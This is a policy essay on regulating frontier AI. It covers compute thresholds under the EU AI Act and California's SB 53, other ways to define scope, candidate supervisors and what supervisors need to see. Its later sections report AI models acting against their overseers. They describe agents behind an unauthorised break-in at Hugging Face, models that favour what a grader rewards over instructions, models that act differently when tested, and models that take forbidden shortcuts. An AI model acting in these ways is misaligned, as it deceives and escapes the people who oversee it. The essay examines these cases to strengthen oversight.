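Parameters are the model's weights. The 6 is there because each parameter needs about two operations per token to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose the developer then spends 9 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning. The total comes to 1.08 × 10^26.

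| Regime | Counting pretraining only: 1.8 × 10^25 | Counting all training: 1.08 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Systemic-risk duties apply | Systemic-risk duties apply |
| California, revenue above $500 million | No frontier duties | Safety framework, risk assessments, internal-use summaries, model reports, incident reports |
| California, revenue of $500 million or less | No frontier duties | Basic model reports and incident reports |

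The later training makes no difference in Europe, since pretraining alone exceeds the threshold. It does determine whether the model is covered in California, because SB 53 counts fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning and other material changes. The right-hand column therefore applies there.

The example puts 83 per cent of training compute in the stages after pretraining, with much more reinforcement learning than was usual when lawmakers first proposed these thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that the standard view then put about 99 per cent of compute in pretraining, and that by 2025 observers put the later stages at 10 to 20 per cent. Even at 20 per cent, the model in the example would total only 2.25 × 10^25 FLOP and stay well outside California's scope.

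A small accounting choice could also change the outcome. Suppose a tenth of the reinforcement learning crashed and the engineers reran that part. If the developer left out the failed attempt, the total would fall to 9.9 × 10^25, just under California's threshold. SB 53's definition has no rule for failed runs, or for the compute that another model uses to write training examples. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such questions have answers, but they expect states to choose different answers and companies near a threshold to pick whichever answer keeps them below it. Officials might then spend their time checking how companies counted their compute.

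### What training compute misses

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. Such a model usually does better when it has more time to reason, but a threshold for training compute doesn't count the compute used for that reasoning. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* compares o1, at its high reasoning setting, with GPT-4o, a similar model without the reasoning training. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, o1 scored 77 per cent and GPT-4o scored 48. On a set of hard mathematics problems, o1 scored 95 per cent and GPT-4o scored 50. The extra training took little compute, and Epoch AI estimates that using the same amount for more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

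California's decision to count reinforcement learning in its compute total corrects only part of this, because the total counts every operation equally. An operation spent on reasoning training can add far more capability than one spent on pretraining.

Distillation causes a similar problem, because a small model trained on a larger model's answers can gain much of the larger model's skill with little training compute of its own. Counting the larger model's compute too would bring many harmless small models under oversight, but a dangerous one could be missed if it isn't counted.

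Developers also wrap models in software that gives them tools, memory and ways of dividing up work. A company could run hundreds of small models in parallel on one task, each below any threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume such a group is safer than a single large model. Developers can also improve this software after the model is finished, without any new training for a regulator to count.

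Training also requires less compute as methods improve. A LessWrong post, *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, cites an Epoch AI estimate which implies that better pretraining methods halve the compute needed to reach a given level of performance every 4.5 to 14.3 months. After one halving, a developer could match the example's pretraining with 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP and fall below the EU threshold. The range is wide, and Epoch's own researchers recently called the evidence "pretty shoddy", so nobody can predict how often lawmakers would need to lower a threshold to keep pace.

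Lowering the threshold would also bring in more companies. A law meant to cover a fixed level of danger should lower its threshold as training gets cheaper, while a law meant to cover only the leading developers should raise it as training runs get bigger. Compute remains a good way to find those developers, since their largest models will probably exceed any threshold now in law. It is much less reliable for finding every dangerous model, including the smaller ones that the same companies make.

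### Could another measure do better?

#### Tested capability

The most direct approach would be to apply the law to any model that tests show to be dangerous, but a developer could then avoid the law by not looking for dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this incentive perverse, particularly while the public depends on developers to find such abilities. They also note that dangerous properties may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure.

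The AI Act sets a compute threshold but lets evidence of capability override it. The legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them. Its provider can try to rebut that presumption with evidence such as test scores, but not with promises of good safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. This power is the best available way to cover capable models that distillation or cheaper training keeps below the threshold, provided that officials learn about them in time.

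The definition has a flaw, though. The Commission says the level that counts as "high-impact" will change as models improve. A developer could build a model in 2028 that is as dangerous as the best of 2026 and argue that it is no longer among the most advanced, even though better models would not make it any less useful to someone planning an attack.

#### Research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Officials would find spending easier to track than training methods, and the list of companies would change slowly. A company might split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators can already treat companies under common control as one. The split would also be easy to spot because there are so few companies at the frontier.

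Spending is a better test than revenue for companies that have investors but few customers. A developer could raise several billion dollars, train a model above 10^26 FLOP and keep it entirely in-house. With little revenue, it would escape the heaviest duties under California's SB 53, including the summaries of risk from internal use, the only use its model would have. SB 53 tells its reviewers that the category of large developers should cover "well-resourced" companies, but a revenue test would leave this one out.

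Any spending test still misses a cheap but dangerous model, and the $1 billion figure is only illustrative. The test would work best alongside a compute threshold, so that meeting either one would be enough to be covered.

#### How well a model predicts text

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposes perplexity as a measure that developers could share in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. To calculate log-perplexity, engineers take the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a test text, then average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A lower score means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a 50 per cent chance would score 0.69.

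Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people can understand and monitor AI better. His proposal concerns the pace of development, but lawmakers could use the same kind of score to decide which models a law covers. Unlike compute, the score would reflect more efficient training methods, which improve prediction without using more operations.

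Scores are hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their score per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with negative log probabilities that add up to 700, the one that splits it into 1,000 tokens scores 0.70 and the one that splits it into 1,250 scores 0.56. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion. Developers would still have to agree on a test text and keep it out of their training data, whereas OpenAI's published scores come from its own private code.

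The larger problem is that the score covers only pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply by Anthropic's chief science officer that includes the company's own results, calls the measure an excellent research tool but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that in OpenAI's figures the score barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and reasoning.

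Ivanov's study of open-weight reasoning models, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, offers similar evidence. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on a general index of capability still rose over time, about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models (with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models. If it does, a law that relied on perplexity would have to raise its capability estimates for almost all models each year.

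The score can also change quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the newer rate, a fall from 0.70 to 0.68, Pachocki's whole range, would take about seven weeks. Supervisors should ask for perplexity because a sudden fall is a useful warning, but perplexity is too incomplete a measure to be the only test of who is covered.

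### Who is wrongly left out, and who is wrongly caught?

Any definition of scope should make clear whether it covers models that never leave the company. California handles this basic question well, since a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a large enough model, whether or not it plans to sell it. The AI Act is less clear. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Commission's guidelines narrow this exception by treating internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU.

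A model used only to help design its successor would be a hard case. The developer could call this use research, while the Commission could reply that the successor is the product. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so the developer might win. Lawmakers could settle this by covering any model above the threshold from the start of training, as California does.

Europe exempts providers of open-source models without systemic risk from certain technical documentation duties and, if they are based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. The licence must be truly open, so a developer that bans commercial use or requires companies with many users to get a separate licence does not qualify. The definitions in California's SB 53 make no exception for open weights. Both laws treat the most powerful open models like closed ones, which is sensible because publishing a model's weights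 does not make it less capable. Smaller open models remain outside the strictest rules, though California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may later need further legislation.

Compute thresholds can also burden companies whose models pose little extra danger. A developer might use 2 × 10^25 FLOP inefficiently and end up far behind the leaders. In Europe it could ask the Commission to lift the systemic-risk label, though its duties would continue while officials decided. The Commission's guidelines also exclude narrow systems, such as a model trained only to transcribe speech, even if it used 10^24 FLOP, ten times the compute that normally suggests a general-purpose model. California has no comparable procedure for a developer whose mediocre model crosses its threshold, but its revenue test limits the burden on smaller developers.

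Companies that modify someone else's model are the hardest to classify. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they take on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the worked example, a third is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have applied a similar threshold, 3 × 10^25 FLOP, to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, according to a California State Assembly analysis. SB 53 has no separate threshold for modifiers. It defines a frontier developer by the compute the company itself has used or intends to use, which appears to leave out a company that downloads a large model and modifies it using little compute.

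Under the European rule, a developer that keeps its compute secret could cause a customer that modifies its model to become a regulated provider. If the customer can't find out or estimate the compute used for a systemic-risk model, its threshold becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. In the example, that is about a tenth of the threshold it would face if it knew the true figure.

Neither figure would cover someone who removes an open-weight model's safeguards, which takes only a tiny fraction of the original compute. But the Commission's underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an indication of that. Officials could therefore treat the removal of safeguards as such a change, however little compute it took. They should say so in advance, because companies that customise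 models for ordinary business need to know that they are not the target.

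## Who should supervise?

Once a law covers a developer, someone has to question its engineers and decide what to do about the answers. The five main candidates are a new independent agency, an office in an existing ministry, a security agency, a body that the industry funds under public oversight, and private verifiers that the government approves. The supervisor needs independence from companies and politicians, staff who understand the models, a right to see those models, the public's trust, and the ability to keep secrets.

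The heads of the leading developers now accept the need for outside checks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all want independent testing before release and a US-led system that can limit access to models it finds too dangerous. But Amodei has suggested copying how the Federal Aviation Administration supervises aviation, according to SiliconANGLE, while Hassabis would copy the brokerage industry's own regulator.

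### A commission, a ministry or a security agency

In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) argues for a new agency with about five members, including a chair. It could investigate companies, demand regular reports, make rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders. Sunstein leaves open whether it should license models or take its funding from AI companies. Several members would bring more points of view and deliberate more than a single head would, and making the agency independent would reduce political pressure on them.

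In US law, an agency is independent if the president can dismiss its leaders only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court has recently rejected that protection for most agencies, though not for the Federal Reserve. The theory is that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the people who exercise it. Sunstein thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that Congress could make an AI commission independent. The president could instead publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause. No court could enforce the promise, but he thinks it could still matter.

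Such a promise would be least reliable when the commission most needed it, for example when it delayed a model that the president wanted released. Even without legal protection, though, having five members would help. A president might have to dismiss three people in public to reverse a decision, but might persuade a single official with a private phone call.

A ministry can start sooner because it already has staff and buildings. The EU took this approach when it put its AI Office inside the Commission. In the United States, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could build on the testing that CAISI already does in the same department. OpenAI, in a June 2026 blueprint for federal rules, also pointed to the government's secure computing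 facilities and its expertise in defending against cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear attacks.

The Under Secretary would have little independence, since the Commerce Secretary would make the appointment and serves at the president's pleasure. Commerce also exists partly to promote American business, so an official who delayed a model might be working against colleagues who wanted to sell it abroad. Money could be a problem too. Ball notes that the Commerce bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has outdated computer systems and too little funding, even though both parties support its work. Hiring experts may be easier than critics of government expect, since Ball accepts that the US and British AI institutes have recruited capable people.

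It makes more sense for the NSA to run classified tests for a supervisor than to be the supervisor. A security agency would be best at keeping secrets, and the NSA's director already decides which models the June executive order covers. In the imagined launch, the NSA's staff could probably judge better than anyone how much the agent would help a skilled attacker break into a waterworks. But they would have less experience relevant to judging whether a model deceives its developer. Foreign governments might also suspect that an agency that breaks into computers would keep a newly discovered weakness for its own use.

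### The brokerage industry's regulator as a model

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit body that regulates US brokerage firms. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join, and they fund it through fees based on their revenue, staff and trading. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, reviews FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry representatives.

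In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body on this pattern. The federal government would oversee it, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would have to pay for leading researchers and large amounts of computing power.

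The body would choose a set of tests and call any model that scored above certain thresholds "frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open. At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, attempts to get round safeguards and signs of deception. They would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on national security, and update the tests about every three months. Developers would help design the early tests, but later the body would write its own and keep them secret so nobody could train a model to pass them.

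Once the process had proved reliable, a model would have to pass it before being deployed in the United States. Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough. Peers reports in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported the proposal.

In the imagined launch, the testers would have three weeks with the agent and a good chance of finding the controller problem, but during the voluntary stage they could only advise the developer to wait. Even the compulsory version would not cover internal use before the review. FINRA's powers also depend on the SEC, which has its own experts and legal authority over the same firms. An AI body modeled on FINRA would need a comparable public agency above it, so the government would still have to build its own expertise.

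### Five problems with the plan

Days after Hassabis published the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style plan developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement. Vinh Nguyen (formerly the NSA's chief AI officer), Elham Tabassi (formerly chief AI adviser at the US standards agency) and Kat Duffy responded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They consider a FINRA-style body a reasonable choice but identify five problems its designers need to solve.

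The first is independence, because companies would fund the people who judge them. A public majority on the board helps, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn of "composition drift", in which the public members develop their own conflicts of interest and the board loses sight of public priorities.

National security is harder than anything FINRA has handled. A test report on an AI model might describe a new way to attack a power grid, whereas no brokerage inspection has produced a finding that was itself a security asset. A body with early access to every leading model would also be a prime target for spies. If it became too secretive, it could turn into an arm of the intelligence services without their usual protections. If it avoided sensitive subjects, the government might first learn of a dangerous ability from an adversary.

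The third problem is legitimacy. Governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would hesitate to accept standards from an industry-funded US body. The American public might not trust it either if it tested only for what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Covering those issues too might win public trust, but the regulators that already deal with them are better placed to do so.

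Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy treat access and talent as one problem. Evaluators currently see models only when companies let them, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements, and most people who can test the best models work in the private sector. Industry money can solve the staff shortage by funding competitive salaries, but only a legal right to see the models can solve the access problem.

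The last problem is that AI capabilities and risks are hard to measure. Models become too capable for existing tests, test results often don't show how uncertain they are, and a certificate may be wrong after the model's next update. All five candidate supervisors would face this problem because they would have to use the same immature science.

#### Splitting the work in three

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would divide the work into three functions, each with its own organisations and funding: writing safety specifications, building testing infrastructure and evaluating models. For the water-utility agent, the specification would define how much help with an attack is too much. The infrastructure would include simulated controllers for the agent to attack. The evaluators would run the test and judge the result.

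Only funders outside the industry would pay for the specifications, so that no AI company could influence the standards it had to meet. Companies would pay for testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an AI engineering organisation, and every evaluator could use them.

This is the best idea in the FINRA debate, because it directs the industry's money to where it can do the least harm. But testing tools can also favour a developer. If the simulated waterworks left out the newest controllers, a dangerous agent might pass. Evaluators would need the right to add tests that the companies had not paid for.

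### Private verifiers

Ball argues that regulation need not be a government monopoly. He proposes private certifiers that would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. He expects them to adopt new technology faster than a government agency would, and thinks philanthropists would help fund them.

Ball worries mainly that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies could press a central regulator to slow down products that compete with them, and that the regulator would end up settling political disputes that belong in a legislature. This is a good argument against an agency with power over every use of AI, but a much weaker one against an agency confined to catastrophic harms, since a lawyers' lobby would gain little from influencing tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons.

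He also expects developers to share secrets more readily with a neutral private body than with a regulator that might use the information against them. That would help companies learn from one another's mistakes, but a supervisor sometimes has to use information against the company that supplied it.

#### How the FRONTIER Act would use them

The FRONTIER Act combines private verifiers with a government regulator. It would require a frontier developer to hire an independent verification organisation if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The Under Secretary would license these private bodies to judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate, including precautions for models the developer uses only internally. Smaller developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion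 in AI spending over the same period would need only a yearly audit of whether they followed their own safety frameworks.

The verifier could see unredacted documents, interview staff and inspect systems. At least every six months, it would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, making it harder for the developer to soften the findings before the Under Secretary saw them. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to check a result. The Under Secretary could also raise the thresholds that determine which companies are covered, but could not lower them to extend the law to cheaper models that turned out to be dangerous.

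Suppose the verifier in the imagined launch concluded today that its last favourable report no longer held because of the controller problem. It would have seven days to tell the developer and the Under Secretary. The developer would then have seven days to propose a response, and the verifier another seven to judge it. The developer's formal answer could reach the Under Secretary on day 28, a week after the agent went on sale. The verifier could recommend a delay but not order one. If it saw an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

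Supporters value the flexibility of this approach. King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, an organisation that promotes such verifiers, wants them to compete and improve their methods. Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his proposal.

Competition makes sense for testing methods but not for deciding how much risk the public should accept. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. These include the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or destroying more than $1 billion of property. A private verifier would therefore have to decide how much economic benefit justifies a given chance of such a catastrophe. The Under Secretary should make that decision in public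 rules, and verifiers should only apply them.

#### When the tested company pays

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy call credit-rating agencies the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. A company that issues a bond usually pays an agency to rate how likely the company is to repay its debt, so an agency that rates strictly risks losing the customer to a more generous rival. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave top ratings to many investments that were based on risky home loans and later collapsed in value.

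AI verifiers could face more pressure because they would have so few customers. If five developers needed a verifier and one firm worked for two of them, losing either could cost the firm half its income. The firm and the developer would both know that when they discussed a critical report.

The bill would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose who funds them. The Under Secretary would revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless the verifier had identified the fault and the developer had failed to fix it. For the yearly audits, the bill forbids payments that depend on the result, but it leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules for licensed verifiers to the Under Secretary.

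Verifiers would also be largely immune from lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's wilful misconduct caused it. Without some protection, one disaster could bankrupt a verifier, and few firms might enter the business. But a careless verifier that missed a flaw leading to $2 billion of property damage could not be sued. The threat of losing its licence would have to deter carelessness, and an official might hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three verifiers existed.

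Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the people who check a developer should not be paid by it or answerable to it. The simplest way to meet that standard is for the supervisor to charge each developer a fee, then choose and pay the verifier. Verifiers would still compete, but for the supervisor's approval rather than the developers'. Another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would use government evaluators.

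### How the candidates compare

| Supervisor | Independence | Expertise | Access | Secrecy | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New commission | Strong against companies; the president could probably dismiss members | Would have to recruit from scratch | Strong if Congress grants it | Would need new secure facilities | Potentially high, with public votes and reasons |
| Office in a ministry | Exposed to ministers and their economic aims | Can build on existing testing teams | Strong in the EU; voluntary at CAISI | Can borrow government facilities | Depends on the government of the day |
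| Security agency | Strong against companies; close to the president | Strong on cyberattacks, narrower elsewhere | Voluntary under the June order | Strongest | Weak, especially abroad |
| Industry-funded body | Depends on its board and public overseer | Can pay competitive salaries | Voluntary at first under Hassabis's plan | Would be a major target for spies | Weak unless the public overseer is strong |
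| Approved private verifiers | Weak if developers choose and pay them | Can hire specialists and compete on methods | Strong under the FRONTIER Act | Spreads secrets across several firms | Depends on who pays them |

The best arrangement would combine some of these. A public body should set the standard and decide what a developer must do, because it can be held to account for a bad decision. Private verifiers could do much of the testing if that body chose and paid them, and a security agency could run the classified tests. In the United States, the public body should be a commission rather than a single Under Secretary, because a president would find a commission harder to control quietly. The Commerce Department could start the work while Congress set up the commission.

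### Should states keep stronger laws?

California, New York and Illinois have acted on AI before Congress. The White House wants Congress to override some state laws, and its March 2026 legislative framework called for "Preempting Cumbersome State AI Laws", according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*. In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft bill that would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Industry, labour and civil society groups all objected to parts of the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

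The July version of the FRONTIER Act narrowed the ban but gave it no end date. States could not adopt or enforce laws that put "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reports. They could still regulate hospitals and other users of AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. State attorneys general could ask to receive federal incident reports and could sue developers that broke the federal rules. The bill does not make clear whether obligations under laws already in force, such as SB 53, would count as "new".

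Supporters of uniform rules don't want developers to have to follow many different laws. Democrat Scott Peters, quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, praised the bill for setting uniform standards instead of leaving a patchwork across fifty states. The July bill was also stricter than California's law in some ways. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident once they had good reason to believe it had happened, compared with 15 days in California. They could be fined up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

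If Congress passed those rules, few developers would face weaker duties than they do now. The greater danger is that the federal rules would become outdated and states could do nothing about it. Congress moves slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees approved eleven AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. States have also given Congress ideas. The June draft built on the independent audits in Illinois's bill, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

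The November version replaced uniform national rules with a federal minimum, which states could exceed. Neither version is law. Under a federal minimum, Illinois could require more frequent audits, and California could give its officials the right to test models. A federal minimum is the better approach, as long as states accept federal reports wherever they ask for the same information. Otherwise, engineers could spend the days after an incident reporting the same information several times.

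States should have less power to stop a model than to ask questions about it. A developer might be unable to withdraw an agent from one state without disrupting customers elsewhere, so one governor could in effect decide for the whole country. Classified test results are also safer in one federal office than in fifty state offices. A state official who finds a serious danger should still be able to demand an urgent federal review, with a deadline and a written answer.

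## What must the supervisor be able to see?

Whichever body supervises the developers, its staff can ask only about things they can notice. Until recently, outsiders mostly saw a model shortly before its release. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models before launch. These teams tested GPT-5's ability to hack, deceive, evade oversight, plan laboratory work and carry out long tasks alone. But such tests, like a licence for release, may come after the developer has used the model internally for months.

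### Why a review at release comes too late

Apollo Research tests whether models secretly work against their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes what testers miss if they see only the finished model. Some of the worst dangers may arise during internal deployment, when a model could start running without permission or tamper with its successor. Many dangers also depend on the company's practices, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs and what staff do after an alert. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently during it, which makes the results harder to trust.

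The break-in at Hugging Face shows how much can happen before a release. The first unauthorised traffic appeared in May, and an audit explained it two months later. On 28 July OpenAI announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model mainly responsible, and it published its official report in late August. OpenAI also let the evaluation organisation METR investigate the agents' behaviour. METR planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited it back twice because the data behind its early drafts had limitations.

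A supervisor who could read OpenAI's network records might have asked about the traffic in May. She might have misunderstood it, as the engineers did, but she would have had two more months to discover the mistake.

Reviews can take place on regular dates instead of at model launches. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four weeks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, including their unedited written reasoning. A supervisor should conduct this kind of review several times a year, so that a company cannot avoid one by keeping a model in-house.

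### What to look for at each stage

A supervisor who had followed the water-utility agent from the beginning would have needed to see three things before training started: the developer's plans for computing power, its forecasts of the model's abilities, and the time it had set aside for safety tests. If the plan gave the testers four days, she could have objected months before the launch. Such plans would also be useful to rivals. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material that the company cannot publish. An official can instead read the plans at the company's offices without taking a copy.

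During training, developers save intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints, and record its attempts at each task. By comparing checkpoints, a supervisor could see a bad habit develop. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI in which, as reinforcement learning went on, models increasingly favoured what the grader would reward over users' instructions or the stated wishes of OpenAI's leaders. A supervisor who saw only the final model would find it hard to tell when that began.

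Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This text might reveal that a model knew a shortcut was forbidden and took it anyway, although it is not always a reliable account of why the model acted. Developers guard it closely because competitors could train their own models on it. Training data can contain personal information, so a supervisor should have to give a reason before searching it.

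Once staff start to use the model, the supervisor needs activity logs, which record the commands an agent ran, the accounts it used and the actions a person approved. She might learn from them that the agent gained access to the company's code in March and that engineers stopped checking its changes in May, so both its reach and its responsibility had grown. She also needs security records, such as records of attempts to copy the weights and of alerts that staff closed without investigating, to judge whether the company could keep control of the model.

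Activity logs contain employees' messages and unreleased code, and an intruder could use security records to find the company's weakest points. Weekly counts, such as the number of actions nobody approved, would usually be enough for routine monitoring. The supervisor could open the full logs when a count looked wrong.

At release, she should see every test result, including results from tests that the developer abandoned or ran with weaker safeguards. She also needs the safety case, which is the developer's argument, with evidence, that the model is safe enough for its intended use. Finally, she needs to know how the company reached its decision, including who objected, what evidence they had and who overruled them. The engineers in the imagined launch disagree about how much the agent would help a skilled attacker, and a polished report might give only the majority's view.

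Developers can share this kind of material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists evidence from an earlier review, including a draft of an internal review of an Anthropic risk report and answers to more than two dozen questions. But engineers who expect an official to read everything may stop writing down their doubts. A supervisor could ask for each side's final argument instead of every message, and she should not treat a written objection as proof that the company did something wrong.

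After release, customers can give the agent new kinds of access, for example by letting it control a pump. The supervisor would need reports of major new access, incidents and attempted misuse. She would rarely need to read customers' conversations. If a hospital used the agent, she would learn more about how much responsibility it had from the number of prescriptions it changed without approval than from patients' names.

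When a developer retires a model, copies may remain on its servers and some customers may keep using the old version. A supervisor needs to know where the copies are and who can run them, and needs the developer to keep logs long enough to investigate incidents discovered late. Keeping logs reduces privacy, since they may contain personal information that the company would otherwise delete. OpenAI set a useful precedent when it decided to encrypt the model behind the Hugging Face break-in, because encryption restricts use of a model without destroying the evidence.

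### How much research do the models do?

During internal deployment, a supervisor could also track how much of a developer's research its models do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. If the share keeps rising, the company could approach recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little or no human direction.

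The trend is more informative than the exact percentage, because the estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models and depends on what counts as leading a piece of work. Suppose Claude proposes ten experiments, a researcher picks one, and Claude runs it and writes up the result. A rater could decide that either of them led the work. A supervisor should set one definition for every developer and have people check a sample of the ratings.

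The amount of code produced is easier to count but can be misleading. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company said this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

Surveying staff has problems too. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on an employee survey to argue that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) found that the survey was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic's summary had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

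METR later looked for better evidence inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff there for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

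Outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration in AI progress because some of the evidence came from unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Data from unreleased models undermines that argument. Including it raised one estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate.

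Such estimates can determine when a company has to take further precautions. Anthropic, for example, has an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A supervisor should have the data to judge for herself whether models have crossed it.

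METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public cannot see it. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence that, by METR's own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

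### The assessors already inside

Embedded assessors are outside evaluators with standing access inside a developer, such as METR's team at Anthropic. Amodei promised such access in September 2026, and Altman then pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would offer it too. The two companies have since set quite different terms.

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The terms let METR say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

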